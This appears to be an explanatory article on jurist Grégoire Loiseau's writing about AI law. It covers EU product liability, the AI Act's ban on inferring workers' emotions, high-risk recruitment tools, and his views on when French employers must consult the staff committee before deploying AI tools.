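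The Commission instead proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022. It announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal and formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*. The EU therefore has no general liability regime specific to AI.

The EU did reform the law on defective products. Its 2024 directive replaces the 1985 directive and expressly counts software and AI systems as products, as Touati and colleagues explain. France has until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law. According to the European Parliament's *Responsabilité du fait des produits défectueux* (2024), the directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Older products remain under the old rules.

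Loiseau had argued for using product liability instead of giving robots legal personality, and the EU has done so. But it had to update the rules first, which suggests that the claim that product liability "already covers the damage" was a little too confident for AI in general. The claim was stronger for robots, since a robot is a physical object and more obviously a product than software is.

### *Droit de l'intelligence artificielle*

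Loiseau's work on AI soon went beyond the question of robot personality. He and Alexandra Bensamoun co-edited *Droit de l'intelligence artificielle*, which LGDJ published in 2019, with new editions in 2022 and 2026. The book grew from 444 pages in the first edition to 593 in a later one.

Loiseau wrote the chapter on AI and the law of persons, a subject that also comes up in his textbook on persons. The chapter is available only in the book, so Rouvière's summary of the 2018 article remains the best public guide to Loiseau's position.

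The law changed a great deal between editions. The first came out before the European Parliament rejected legal personality for robots. The second came out afterwards, while the AI Act, the EU regulation that sets duties according to the level of risk, was still a proposal. By the third, the EU had adopted the AI Act and a new product liability directive, and the Commission had withdrawn its proposal on AI liability.

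## What has Loiseau written on employment law and AI at work?

Most of Loiseau's recent publications are on employment law, and many are for people who apply it. He has co-written three books for practitioners and published many articles on platforms, personal data and AI. Most of the articles are behind paywalls, so the best freely available evidence of his views on AI at work is a summary of two talks from 2024 and a commentary on a court order from 2025.

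### Three books for practitioners

Loiseau has co-written a Dalloz reference book on staff representation, in which elected or union-appointed colleagues speak for employees to their employer. He has co-written another on collective bargaining, in which employers and trade unions negotiate agreements on pay, hours and other conditions for a whole company or industry. He also co-wrote an earlier guide to health and safety committees.

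That guide, *Le Guide du comité d'hygiène, de sécurité et des conditions de travail*, won the Conseil constitutionnel's prize for books on legal practice in 2015 and reached a second edition in 2017. Loiseau wrote it with Pascal Lokiec, Laurence Pécaut-Rivolier and Pierre-Yves Verkindt. The committees, known as CHSCTs, dealt with risks at work, and a guide of this kind helps members and employers learn what a committee may ask for and when. The timing of the second edition was unlucky, because in September 2017 the government merged the CHSCT with the works council and the staff delegates to form today's staff committee, the *comité social et économique* (CSE).

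*Le Droit de la représentation du personnel*, by Loiseau, Lokiec, Pécaut-Rivolier and Maud Vialettes, covers staff representatives, including the CSE, and reached its third edition in 2025. A personnel manager might use it to check whether the company has to consult the committee before reorganising a department. Loiseau wrote *Le Droit de la négociation collective* with Gaëlle Dumortier, Lokiec and Pécaut-Rivolier. It covers questions such as whether a pay agreement is valid and whom it binds. It won the same prize in 2022, and the second edition followed in 2024.

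Lokiec and Verkindt are employment-law professors from Paris 1. Pécaut-Rivolier has been a judge at the Cour de cassation, while Dumortier and Vialettes come from the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. Having both courts represented is useful because ordinary courts hear some French employment disputes, such as those over staff elections, while administrative courts hear others, such as challenges to the state's approval of a large redundancy plan.

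### Platforms and personal data

CESE's page on its December 2018 hearing with Loiseau does not include his answers, so it does not show whether AI came up.

His later articles on digital work begin with problems that have little to do with AI. A delivery courier may be self-employed on paper while an app allocates the orders, sets the price and can cut the courier off. If the courier is in fact an employee, the platform owes paid leave and must follow the rules on dismissal. French courts decide whether someone is an employee by looking for subordination, meaning the power to give orders, check the work and punish failures. Loiseau wrote about transport platforms in 2022 and then about platforms that supply staff to other businesses. The title of his 2024 article in *Droit social*, "L'imposture du travail temporaire non salarié" ("The sham of temporary work without employee status"), strongly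 suggests that he objects to at least one version of this business.

The EU adopted a directive on platform work on 23 October 2024, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It creates a presumption that a worker is an employee where the facts indicate control by the platform. It also regulates the software that supervises workers and makes decisions about them, and Loiseau has since drawn on these rules in writing about ordinary companies.

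The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives employees a right to a copy of the data their employer holds on them, which can help them prepare a lawsuit. Loiseau published an article on the "overflows" of this right in 2022 and another on collective bargaining over personal data in 2023.

Loiseau was still writing regularly about platforms and data when his chapter on AI and employment law appeared in *Un droit de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), a collective volume edited by Castets-Renard and Eynard.

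### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Loiseau wrote about emotion analysis before the EU banned most uses of it at work. In 2023 he published "L'analyse des émotions en phase de recrutement", on its use in recruitment, and "Le traitement algorithmique des émotions du travailleur", on the algorithmic treatment of workers' emotions. In 2024 he wrote in JCP S, the employment-law edition of *La Semaine Juridique*, about what the AI Act means for employment relations, and in 2025 about the European Commission's guidelines on that ban. None of these four articles has an open summary.

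Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The French trade union confederation CGT (2025) tells workers that management cannot deploy such tools.

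The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a pulse, so it does not apply to software that looks for anger in the wording of an email. Fatigue and pain count as physical states rather than emotions, so a haulage company may use a camera to detect a sleepy driver. The Commission interprets the two exceptions strictly in its guidelines. For instance, an employer cannot use the medical exception to justify monitoring everybody's stress levels.

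Other AI tools for managing people are usually lawful but "high-risk". These include software that filters applications, evaluates candidates, allocates tasks based on personal traits, monitors performance, or helps to decide on promotion and dismissal. The supplier of such a system has to manage risks, check the quality of the data and document how the system works. The employer has to follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs, and tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it.

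The starting date for these duties is less settled. When CMS Francis Lefebvre announced an October 2025 conference with Loiseau, it expected the whole Act to apply by August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, until December 2027 at the latest for employment tools, so the August 2026 date in older guides may be outdated.

### A recruiter who scores faces

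Suppose a chain of shoe shops asks applicants for sales jobs to record a short video. Software tracks their facial expressions, scores each applicant out of 100 for enthusiasm, and lists the top 20 for the recruiter.

A face is biometric data and enthusiasm is an inferred emotion. Applicants do not work for the chain yet, but the Commission's guidelines count recruitment as part of the workplace. The chain has no medical or safety reason for the scoring, so it is illegal. The ban has no exception for cases where applicants consent or a person makes the final choice.

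The chain might then switch to software that scores a transcript of the answers instead of the video. The ban would not cover this tool, but it would still be in the high-risk category because it evaluates candidates. The GDPR applies to both versions, since CNIL, the French data protection authority, treats the information a recruiter gathers on a candidate as personal data.

French law restricted this long before the AI Act. LPA-CGR's *La gestion des données personnelles à l'épreuve du recrutement* (2024) explains that, under article L. 1221-6 of the Labour Code, information requested from candidates may serve only to assess their ability to do the job or their professional aptitude. The chain would have trouble showing that a computer's measurement of a smile predicts who can sell shoes. It must also tell candidates about its methods in advance. A rejected applicant might well have won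 under these older rules, but would have had to argue about relevance, which the ban makes unnecessary.

### What Loiseau wants from employment law

Loiseau gave his two talks at a seminar on AI and employment at the French economy ministry on 21 May 2024, the day the EU gave the AI Act its final approval. According to the Direction générale du Trésor's summary, *Intelligence artificielle et emploi* (2024), he called the Act rather poor protection for workers, though he acknowledged its ban on emotion recognition. Chagny (2025) gives a reason to agree with him in *Règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle*, writing that the legislators approached AI as a product to be put on the market and did not design the Act for workplace questions.

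Loiseau was fairly calm about AI's effect on jobs. He insisted that AI replaces tasks, not jobs, and said that French employment law already has the tools to deal with the change. Companies can plan ahead for the skills they will need, under a procedure he considered underused. They also have a duty to train their staff. He thought this training should go beyond adapting people to their current post and prepare them for other work if some of their tasks disappear. He did not want employers to leave this to French workers' personal training accounts. If training is not enough, the law allows technological change to justify a redundancy.

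These tools protect people who already have a contract. At the same seminar, Angelica Salvi Del Pero, an economist at the OECD, reported that companies were adjusting to AI mainly through retirements, resignations and reduced hiring. An employer's duty to train its staff doesn't help a graduate whom nobody hires. The distinction between tasks and jobs has a similar weakness, because a company that automates a third of the tasks in a team of nine may decide it needs only six people.

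Loiseau was more worried about health and power. Employers have long had a duty to keep workers safe, and he said that AI mainly affects mental rather than physical health. He also thought that people associate AI with a kind of infallibility, which gives employers more power. A bad appraisal is harder to dispute if everyone assumes the computer must be right.

He therefore proposed a right to have a human explain a fully automated decision, and possibly a right to contest decisions that substantially affect working conditions. The GDPR already bans fully automated decisions with significant effects, subject to exceptions. Where it allows them because of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation for many decisions based on high-risk systems. Loiseau's proposal would still be useful if it put these rights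 into the Labour Code, where employees and their representatives are more likely to look for them.

He also wanted a national agreement between employers and unions on digital technology and AI. He said that when a company introduces an AI system that affects employees' rights or conditions, the employer should pay for an expert to assess the risks. The staff committee now ordinarily pays a fifth of the cost, which is a lot for a committee with a small budget.

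### When does an employer have to consult the staff committee?

French companies with at least 50 employees must consult the CSE before introducing new technology. The committee gives an opinion and cannot veto the project, but a judge can suspend it if the employer fails to consult the committee. The first disputes had already reached the courts by March 2025, when Bulletin Joly Travail published Loiseau's article on AI and workplace dialogue, along with pieces by Patrice Adam on the AI Act and by Lokiec on controlling algorithms.

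Loiseau discusses three court decisions in "Intelligence artificielle : le forçage de la consultation du CSE" (2025), a commentary on his law firm's website. In the title, he accuses the courts of forcing consultation. In February 2025 a judge in Nanterre held that some AI tools had been in use for too long to count as an experiment, so the employer should have consulted the committee (CSE). In July a judge in Créteil suspended generative AI tools at a press group until consultation was complete. Loiseau mainly criticises a Paris order of 2 September 2025 about France Télévisions, the public broadcaster.

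One of the two tools the broadcaster was introducing was a new version of a chatbot for personnel questions, which it had first adopted three years earlier. The judge did not require another consultation, because the technology was the same and the committee had already given its opinion on the original. Loiseau agrees, and suggests a general rule that upgrades need no consultation unless they change the system substantially. He points to the platform-work directive, which requires consultation when a company introduces automated monitoring or decision systems or substantially changes their use.

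The other tool was a platform giving staff access to generative AI. About 800 people had used it since 2024, and the company was about to open it to everybody. The judge admitted that its effects on employees were not precisely known but ordered consultation because it might affect how they worked. Loiseau calls this reasoning legally deficient.

His argument depends on the 2017 merger of the works council and the CHSCT into one committee. Before the merger, the works council gave opinions on how technology affected jobs, pay, training and working conditions, while the CHSCT dealt with health and safety. The Labour Code no longer lists such effects, and the Paris judge inferred that any effect on the workers' situation was enough to require consultation. Loiseau replies that the list disappeared because one committee now does both jobs, and that someone still has to identify a concrete, foreseeable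 risk. In his view, the harm need not have happened yet, but mere suspicion is not enough, and the committee cannot start a consultation to obtain an expert's report and then use the report to justify the consultation.

This reading of the reform is plausible but awkward for staff, because they need information to show a risk and consultation is one of the main ways to get it. Loiseau answers that months of use by 800 people left time to spot any problems. That argument is more convincing if the committee knew about the trial and could question the users than if it heard of the trial late.

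Loiseau's argument about timing is stronger. A company can switch off an AI tool, so a committee's late opinion may still change something, whereas consulting a committee after an office has moved is pointless. But suspending a tool has drawbacks, and Loiseau thinks judges should order it only if the company can still take the opinion into account and adjust the tool.

The commentary is more favourable to employers than the 2024 talks. The two are compatible, since someone can want consultation to be better funded but less frequent. His move to CMS Francis Lefebvre does not obviously explain the difference, because he was already a consultant at Flichy Grangé when he spoke at the ministry.

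The courts have not settled the matter. In early 2026 CMS Francis Lefebvre's *Déploiement de l'IA* described judges as rather favourable to staff representatives on consultation, but less consistently so on their right to an expert. Yet on 10 February a Paris court found that an employer did not have to consult its committee before deploying Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software. Loiseau's note on the ruling appeared in Bulletin Joly Travail in April 2026. The note's title gives only the outcome, not his opinion, but the outcome is close to what he had argued for.

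His other known publication from 2026, *Une nouvelle génération d'action de groupe en droit du travail* (Loiseau and Olivier, 2026), is about employment law but not AI. It examines a law of April 2025 that fully opened employment law to group actions, in which one claimant sues on behalf of many people. Loiseau and Olivier expect these actions to be most useful for winning compensation. They think a union that wants to make an employer stop breaking the rules will usually do better with the older action it can bring in the collective interest of the profession.
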